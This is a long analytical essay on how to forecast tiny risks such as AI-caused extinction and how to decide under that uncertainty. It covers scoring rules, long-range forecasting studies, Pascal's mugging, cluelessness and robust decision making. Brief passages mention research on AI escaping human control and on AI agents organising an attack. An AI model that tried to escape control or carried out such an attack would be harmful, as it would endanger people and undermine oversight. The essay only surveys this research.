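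Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if any of the tournament's forecasts deserved trust, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat experts. The new results weaken the case for trusting them, especially on AI. But a forecaster who was wrong about the speed of progress may still be right about what powerful AI would do. Suppose a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent assumed a 25 per cent chance that dangerous AI would exist by 2100. If its arrival became certain, the estimate would rise to only about 1.5 per cent, half the experts' median.

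The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, so the comparison could have missed a weak connection. The institute expects the next group of answers in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

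### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a vast number of results could not be used to tell who exaggerates small risks. Their argument uses the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Lower is better for both, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and result. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent gets a logarithmic score of 0.22 and a forecast of 20 per cent gets 1.61.

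The two systems treat unlikely events very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1 per cent and one who said 0.01 per cent get almost the same Brier score. Under the log score, the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

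Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better log score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

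Without constant factors, their calculation starts from ε, G's lowest forecast, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε by log score and ε² by Brier score, so over all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck makes the average of N scores vary by an amount proportional to 1/√N. For F's advantage to stand out from this variation, N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, by log score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², by Brier score.

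#### If both answer the same questions

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the variation then comes from events on which G's limit makes no difference. For example, F might be unlucky with a series of events that each had an even chance. In a tournament where both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, because they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1 per cent.

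The following is this reference's own calculation, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Let D be G's log score minus F's on one shared question, so that a positive D favours F. If the true probability p is above ε, D is zero. If p is below ε, there are two cases:

- The event doesn't happen, and D is about ε − p.
- The event happens, and D is −ln(ε/p), because G had thought it more likely than F did.

Writing u for p/ε and averaging over all questions gives

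mean of D ≈ ε² ∫₀¹ (1 − u + u ln u) du = ε²/4

variance of D ≈ ε² ∫₀¹ u (ln u)² du = ε²/4

After N questions, F leads by Nε²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. For a 95 per cent chance that F is ahead, the average lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

Nε²/4 ≥ 1.645 × √N × ε/2, so N ≥ 10.8/ε²

For a 1 per cent floor, that is about 108,000 questions. The bell curve is a rough approximation because only about five of the very unlikely events would happen among so many questions. A closer calculation gives about 140,000. For the Brier score, the same method gives 8.1/ε², or about 81,000. So the number is of order 1/ε² by either score, roughly 10⁵ instead of 10⁸ or 10¹².

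An organiser could reduce the number of questions further, to about 1,400, by asking only about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, since the other questions don't distinguish F from G. A tournament of that size would be large but possible, with questions about earthquakes, plane crashes and coups in stable countries. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the overestimation of small risks undetectable.

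People like G probably exist. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a 5 per cent chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high. A tournament on rare events would expose this habit of overestimating unlikely events out of modesty.

It would not show whether his figure for extinction was also too high. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a good record of predicting elections would not make a forecast of an alien landing believable, because the two have so little in common. Testing a 1 per cent forecast directly requires comparable cases, and there are none for extinction by AI. If there were 300 such cases, each with a true risk of 1 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of all of them passing without a disaster, so 300 safe cases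 would be fairly strong evidence that 1 per cent was too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the upper end of their range. But in a footnote they accept that the best strategy is to report the mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent should say about 0.5 per cent. Although this is much closer to the higher figure, it is the actual chance that person faces, just as 25 per cent was for the inhabitants of the 400 planets.

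### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The tournament's first results came within three years, and people who forecast extinction usually look decades ahead. Longer records are rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examine forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. He had asked 13 people in the first year and 34 in the second how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including successful secessions. The 25-year forecasts were, on average:

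| Outcome by the end of the 25 years | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Country became a declared nuclear power | 72% | 52% |
| Country did not | 9% | 13% |
| Border changed | 37% | 41% |
| Border did not change | 14% | 14% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than other well-educated people at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but specialists on borders had no such advantage. Both groups still beat a rule that gave every case the average rate of change, even though that rate was calculated from later events that nobody could have known at the time.

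Some forecasts can therefore be useful over 25 years, but the evidence comes from a favourable case. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly but not too rarely, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters also had a reference class, because they could see which governments had weapons programmes and what had happened to earlier programmes.

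A question about nuclear war is closer to one about extinction, since its only precedent is the Second World War. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. For the period up to 2097 the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 per cent, so their scores so far would not help anyone choose between those forecasts.

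The absence of nuclear war also does not show how great the danger was. Tetlock and colleagues note that the yearly risk might have been 5 per cent, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even with a 5 per cent risk each year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent.

Researchers can check whether a person's forecasts agree with one another without waiting for an outcome. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Answering 1 per cent for both periods is a mistake, and so is adding up the years to get 100 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear specialists, who were the more accurate group, also came closer to this formula. An organiser could similarly ask for the chance of extinction by 2050 and by 2100, and from each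 cause and in total. Contradictory answers would be a reason to distrust a forecaster, though consistent answers could still be far from the truth.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A risk estimate that comes from established physics looks much safer than a hunch. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

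P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the reader's estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

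One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of medical research, that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Papers can also contain serious mistakes that never lead to a retraction.

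One of their examples is the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. But the analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

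After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original estimate.

A flawed argument doesn't make a catastrophe likely, because the total risk also depends on P(X given not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. There are usually no data for this. If the argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, that probability would have to be below about one in 1.5 million to keep the extra risk under two in a billion. Deciding whether it is that low takes judgment, so even a calculation in physics relies on a subjective probability. The asteroid estimate needs some judgment too, though thousands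 of recorded impacts make a hidden mistake less likely.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce this problem. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why any black holes the collider produced would be harmless. They should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would then have detectable effects. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues agreed that the three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them, but they still wanted a wider group of specialists to examine the remaining risk.

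Some people object that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81 per cent. Anyone who defends the 99 per cent figure has to be almost sure of every part of the argument, just as the physicists had to be sure of all 30 steps.

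### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His examples include the chance that people will land on Mars before 2050 and the chance that AI will destroy humanity this century. The usual objection is that probability applies only to well-defined cases, such as drawing a ball from an urn with known contents.

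A probability can be reasonable even when there is little information behind it. Someone about to toss a fair coin should give heads a 50 per cent chance, and so should someone with a bent coin who doesn't know which side it favours. But after ten heads in a row, the first person should stay at 50 per cent, while the second should go much higher. A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence supports it or how far new evidence should move it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of extinction by AI for having little evidence behind them and because reasonable people give very different figures.

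Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative is usually a vague word such as "unlikely" or "negligible". People understand these words in very different ways, and vague words can hide contradictions that numbers would expose. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped criminals shut down the American power grid for a day. They give such an attack a 1 per cent chance. The probability of the attack followed by extinction by AI is then 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. That is ten times their figure for extinction by AI overall, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

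Numbers can also show how opinion changes. In December 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70 per cent, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasts can be useful for an event with few close precedents. But the forecasters could follow troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether the invasion would happen.

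Even a precise number can lead to misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, who chaired the American consumer protection agency, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

A government still has to make a decision even if it refuses to estimate the probability of extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. The essay argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have no others.

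Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of damage. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2 per cent, because halving a 0.2 per cent risk prevents 1 unit of damage on average. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive has treated the risk as lower than that, even if they have never named a figure. The decision doesn't show whether they would put the risk at 0.1 per cent or one in a billion.

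Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. As one of their readers objected, that is also a claim about probabilities, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that a restriction would raise it. Their political argument, that officials shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a guess, avoids this problem because it doesn't claim that the guess is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

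Someone who accepts the invented costs in the example needs only a reason to think the risk is above or below 0.2 per cent, not a precise estimate. The tournament's medians for extinction by AI, 0.38 and 3 per cent, are both above that threshold, though one is about eight times the other. But at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero, and by their estimates the rule would not be worth its cost.

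## How a possible future becomes a call for action

A government needs at least a rough estimate of how likely a danger is before it can compare a rule's cost with a threshold such as 0.2 per cent. Many calls for action skip that estimate. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described how this happens in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some ethicists were then discussing immortality, thought-reading implants, and molecular manufacturing, which would build products atom by atom. They argued from an "if" about a technology that might never exist to a "then" about what needed attention now. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

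One of his examples is that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare for an age of global abundance and organise their economies differently. That may not happen, but the conclusion that people "need to prepare" assumes it will. To justify it, someone would have to show that molecular manufacturing is likely enough, and that economic plans drawn up decades early would still be useful when it arrived. The same reasoning can be used to accuse people. If people could cure ageing, withholding the cure might amount to murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice.

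A trend often makes it easier to drop the "if" from a claim about the future. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress, but that forecast depends on what "similar" means. Ordinary speech runs at roughly 750 letters a minute, which is 6,000 bits at eight bits a letter. Reaching that speed would take more than 600 years if the devices gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, but less than seven years if their speed multiplied by 20 every four years.

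In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let people who had lost their speech communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's guess was too early but not absurd. However, these implants decode attempts to speak. Nordmann objected to treating spelling devices as a step towards reading thoughts, and he saw no existing trend that led there.

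He contrasts this with the claim that, if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, not by working out an ethics for underwater life. Evidence about the past and present helps to answer both questions. It also shows that the claim is exaggerated, since the UN's climate panel expects the sea to rise by roughly 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100. A government that treated the blight story the same way would test the fungus in a greenhouse before drafting laws for the survivors.

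The physicist Richard Jones heard Nordmann make this case at a meeting near Edinburgh. Jones reports in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann worried early ethical debate makes untested futures seem more believable and inevitable, so people forget that they can steer technology. One remedy Nordmann proposed was an expert report on whether molecular manufacturing is possible.

### Wasted concern

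Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) applies this argument to nanotechnology. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had complained that ethics was lagging behind the technology. Six years later the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers, but much of this work was about distant prospects such as mind-reading devices. Doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, which can also alter a patient's mood and even personality, but most of the ethicists overlooked this treatment.

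The editors of one collection defended speculation by arguing that advanced nanotechnology would be so disruptive that even a remote possibility of it deserved thought. Nordmann and Rip answer that the editors considered the harm of being unprepared but not the harm of neglecting something else. The later history of the field supports their argument. According to Umbrello, who has studied the effects of speculation on nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing failed to attract direct research investment, while ordinary nanomaterials became an industry worth billions of dollars.

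Critics of AI extinction scenarios, including Jecker (2024), argue that the scenarios divert attention from nearer problems, such as how to share AI's benefits and risks fairly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call this the Distraction Argument.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no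 consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not distract people from another. But Nordmann's complaint was about how professionals spend their time. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses this trade-off for longtermists, who see improving the far future as a key moral priority. Many of them consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If the main arguments for that view are weak, work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively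 more attractive.

### Preparing for the unlikely

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation is not the real issue. In her view, ethicists should work on the problems where they can do the most good, even if those are not the most likely to arise. Preparing for a severe enough outcome can be worthwhile even if it is improbable. She also argued that refusing to consider speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

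Suppose a year's work on a problem reduces the harm it would do by 1 per cent. If one problem is 90 per cent likely and would do 10 units of harm, the expected reduction is 0.09 units. If another is only 1 per cent likely but would do 10,000 units of harm, the expected reduction is 1 unit, so the year is better spent on the unlikely problem. But if that problem comes from a technology that nobody understands yet, early work may achieve much less. If the work reduces the harm by only 0.05 per cent, the expected reduction falls to 0.05 units, and the likely problem becomes the better choice.

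Roache's principle is sound, but applying it requires numbers that speculative ethics usually lacks. People commonly define risk as probability multiplied by impact. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that this definition is awkward for emerging technologies when the probabilities are "sheer unknowns".

Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, would keep the speculation but treat it as what he calls explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. This means asking what a vision of the future assumes, how much anyone knows about it, and what it reveals about how people see themselves, without drawing up rules for a technology that may never exist. An essay from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. Nordmann does not object to this kind of speculation.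 Descartes, for example, learned from imagining a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, though he did not believe the demon existed.

Somebody still has to decide when to move from exploring a scenario to preparing for it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar defends anticipating AI's effects in futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. The range of such futures can change quickly. In 2007 Nordmann treated human-level AI by 2050 as an incredible future, much like molecular manufacturing. By autumn 2026 AI was substantially speeding up AI research, while molecular manufacturing had made no progress. The two scenarios had looked alike when described, and people could tell them apart only with evidence about the technologies themselves.

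In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's critique to claims that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. For example, a considerable number of the papers linked the loss of control to AI becoming conscious or acquiring similar mental states. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst possible consequences and more on the conditions that would have to come first, including how society uses AI and who controls it.

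Their criticism of those papers may well be fair, but they searched two databases of academic publications in September 2024 and left out books, blogs and commentaries, where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. Some people who worry about extinction have examined the "if" at length. Carlsmith set out six conditions for a catastrophe and gave each a probability, and METR's investigators studied how real AI agents organised an attack. Nordmann's critique applies more strongly to someone who goes straight from "if superintelligence arrives" to a demand for a new law.

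### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

Another argument for action applies almost regardless of how small the probability is. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because a believer stands to gain infinite happiness. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, outweighs every worldly loss. Similar reasoning favours preventing extinction, with a very long future for humanity in place of heaven. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people.

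That reduction is one part in 10²⁰, and the claimed benefit is 10²⁰ lives, so the future must contain about 10⁴⁰ lives. Bostrom reaches numbers of that size by imagining that humanity or its digital descendants settle much of space. For a future confined to the Earth, he suggests 10¹⁶ lives. Even then, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth 100 million lives.

Yudkowsky called the problem with this reasoning "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But whatever probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

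The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. This is only a partial answer, because a donor has to ask how much a gift would change the risk. Even if the risk is 3 per cent, a gift might change it by only one part in a trillion. Still, if a million donors each lower the risk by one part in a hundred million, together they lower it by one percentage point, so it makes sense for them to consider what they can achieve as a group.

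Two other philosophers, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, have shown why the problem is hard to escape. Suppose a dying woman is certain of one more year of good life, and someone offers her a 99.9 per cent chance of a thousand years instead. She would probably accept. Each further offer multiplies her chance by 0.999 and makes the reward vastly longer. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after about 20,700 of them her chance of getting any more life has fallen to one in a billion. To avoid this result, she has to refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off.

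#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

She could refuse the swap that takes her chance below some limit. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that men of that age do not worry about. Under this rule she would give the mugger nothing but still take the blight story into account, since its chance is 6 in 10,000.

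The drawback of ignoring dangers below a probability limit is that the result depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose the limit is one in a million and there are 10,000 independent hazards, each with a chance of one in two million. Someone who considers them one at a time will ignore them all, although the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.5 per cent.

#### Putting a ceiling on value

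She could also decide that beyond a certain point more life adds almost nothing. Applied to humanity, this means that no future, however large, is worth more than some maximum. Suppose the maximum is the value of 100 billion lives, and a future with N lives is worth this fraction of it:

N / (N + 100 billion)

If the mugger's promise has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, it is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, however many lives it offers. But ten trillion lives already reach 99.01 per cent of the maximum possible value. Someone with these values would therefore prefer ten trillion good lives for certain to a 99 per cent chance of a thousand times as many. That preference is hard to reconcile with the belief that every life matters equally, and that belief is why the loss of a large future seemed so terrible.

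#### Accepting the result

Or she could accept every swap. She would then treat every year of life alike and need no arbitrary limit, but she would have to give up any guaranteed benefit, even a cure for malaria, for the promise of a large enough one.

Her decisions would also depend on comparing probabilities that nobody can estimate. If there is a one in 10³⁰ chance that the mugger will keep his word, there may be a similar chance that some other magician rewards people who refuse muggers. Pascal's critics made the same objection when they imagined a god who punishes people who believe in order to be rewarded.

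These three responses give different answers in extreme cases, but the argument for preventing extinction need not rely on such a case. If the risk is 1 per cent and only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 80 million lives. A 1 per cent risk is far above Buffon's limit, and the ceiling in the example lowers the expected loss only to about 74 million. Anyone who believes the risk is that large has a reason to act without assuming anything about space settlement.

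### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen recommends something close to giving up the argument about extinction risk if nobody can say whether it is 1 per cent or one in a billion. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he argues for "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. Nobody at the beginning of printing foresaw the changes it would bring, which arguably included both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, and Cowen thinks people are no better placed to foresee what AI will bring.

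Cowen is distressed by people who argue themselves into fearing AI. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easier to tell than one about a future in which everything fits together. He argues that people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate.

The history of food supplies fits this account better than Tetlock's exercise on Canada did. Ehrlich could easily describe a famine, but it was harder to foresee the new crop varieties and farming methods that helped feed a growing population. But a smashed vase is easy to picture partly because there are so many ways to smash one. If destruction really is easier than creation, people have a reason to expect more of it as well as to imagine more of it, which is a difficulty for the argument.

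### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring. He considers three ways to defend Cowen:

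- **Extinction has a low base rate.** A hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, so the next one probably will too. Alexander answers that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species of human has replaced an earlier one, which gives a rate of about 100 per cent. (This count is loose, since some of the earlier species may have evolved into the later ones, but it shows how much depends on the choice of reference class.)
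- **Extinction is only one of many possibilities.** If there are 100 possible outcomes, each might have a 1 per cent chance. But anyone could then reduce the danger from the starship by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit, such as buying uranium or seeking converts. Nothing makes the items on such a list equally likely.
- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Alexander recalls people who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

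Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent. He also proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance, but this rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50 per cent chance, because at most one of them can be true.

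None of the three defences covers Cowen's best argument, which is that upheaval is unavoidable. He writes that most Americans have enjoyed relative safety and seen no truly radical technological change during his lifetime. He expects that period to end whatever anyone decides about AI. People therefore have to choose between kinds of upheaval, and AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks. Cowen is comparing two dangerous courses, so he does not commit the fallacy.

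But a radical agnostic can't make that comparison. Cowen predicts that the good from coming technological changes will "considerably outweigh the bad", and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, his readers have no more reason to trust these forecasts than the ones he rejects. His agnosticism therefore doesn't support his advice to "take the plunge".

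### The burden of proof

Cowen argues that being able to picture a catastrophe isn't enough reason to expect it, while Alexander cautions against assuming we are safe because no catastrophe comes to mind. Neither argument establishes who has to produce evidence.

Nordmann puts the burden of proof on whoever raises the alarm, just as people demanded evidence that global warming was real. He complains that Bostrom and Toby Ord reversed this burden in a paper on technologies for improving intelligence by asking opponents to show that they were not just biased in favour of the way things are. He compares this to demanding that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

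Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the alarm, because he thinks some errors are worse than others. Emergency wards test many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With eight billion lives at stake, he argues, people need very strong evidence to dismiss the danger from AI. He suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for acceptable risk. He also warns about confident managers. NASA's managers told the *Challenger* inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

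Much of this disagreement goes away once the two sides say what action they have in mind. Suppose again that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage. A safety study that costs 0.1 units and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth doing if the risk is above 0.1 per cent. A ban that costs 100 units and halves the risk is worth it only if the risk is above 20 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore support the study and oppose the ban. Price is right that little evidence is needed to justify investigating a terrible danger, and Nordmann is right that a demand for costly action needs much more.

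Price also counts the eight billion lives only in favor of a ban. If AI could help prevent an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, as Cowen hopes, a needless ban might be a catastrophic error too.

### When acting and not acting are equally obscure

If either course could end in disaster, people may have no idea which is better in the long run. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman imagined a bandit around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even a trivial act can affect who meets whom and when they conceive children, and its effects may spread for as long as humanity lasts. Lenman took this as an objection to judging acts by all their consequences, since nobody can know most of them.

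Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many cases in which we can't foresee an act's distant effects are less troubling than they look. If I help a stranger across the road, I might delay him by a minute and so bring about the birth of a tyrant. But I have no reason to think this is more likely if I help him than if I walk past, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and I can choose based on the benefit I foresee. Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness, in which there are real arguments on both sides about which option the distant effects favour, and no clear way to weigh them.

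Slowing down AI seems to be a complex case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 0 to 4 percentage points, but raise the risk from pandemics and war by 1 to 2 points because AI would not be available to help. The delay could then change the total risk by anything from a 3-point decrease (4 − 1) to a 2-point increase (2 − 0), and the evidence gives no reason to prefer any estimate in that range.

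In 2021 Andreas Mogensen examined a permissive rule under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every estimate that the evidence allows. The rule permits both delaying AI and continuing to develop it. In Mogensen's own example, donors choose between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants the wishes of sick children. He argues that once donors take the very long run into account, the rule may not even require them to prefer the malaria charity.

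In a complex case, adding a small, certain benefit to one option doesn't settle the choice. If a delay would also definitely do good equivalent to a 0.1-point reduction in risk, its net effect would range from 3.1 points better to 1.9 points worse, so both options would still be acceptable. In a simple case like the stranger's, the same benefit would have settled the choice.

If the distant effects of acting and not acting are equally obscure, speculating about them gives no reason to prefer either. This weakens a campaigner's case for delay based on one frightening story, but it doesn't support carrying on by default, because the effects of carrying on are just as obscure. Some people respond by looking for robust policies, which do acceptably well on all the estimates. Others try to narrow the range of estimates, which doesn't require an exact probability. For example, if research showed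 that a delay would lower the risk from AI by at least 2.5 points, the net reduction in risk would be between 0.5 and 3 points, and delay would be the better choice on every remaining estimate.

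## Using scenarios to set priorities without trusting their odds

Often nobody can narrow the range of estimates before a decision is due, so planners look for a robust policy instead. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a procedure for finding one, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners start with the choices people have now and identify the futures in which each would turn out badly.

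### From policies to futures

A government worried about the blight story would first list policies, such as keeping its six-week grain reserve or doubling it. It would then use a computer to generate many futures by varying what it can't control: how many harvests fail, how long exporters ban sales, and what grain costs to store. Ten values for each give 1,000 futures, and Lempert and colleagues work with hundreds to millions. The government would then search for the futures in which each policy fails. Perhaps the doubled reserve lasts through one bad harvest but runs out whenever two fail in a row. The government would then revise the policy, for instance by paying farmers to plant potatoes after a first failure, and search again. Finally, it would choose warning signs that would lead it to change the policy again, such as the first field in which the fungus infects both wheat and rice.

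Lempert and colleagues compare policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy in that future. A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures, and preferably also by the standards of people with different values.

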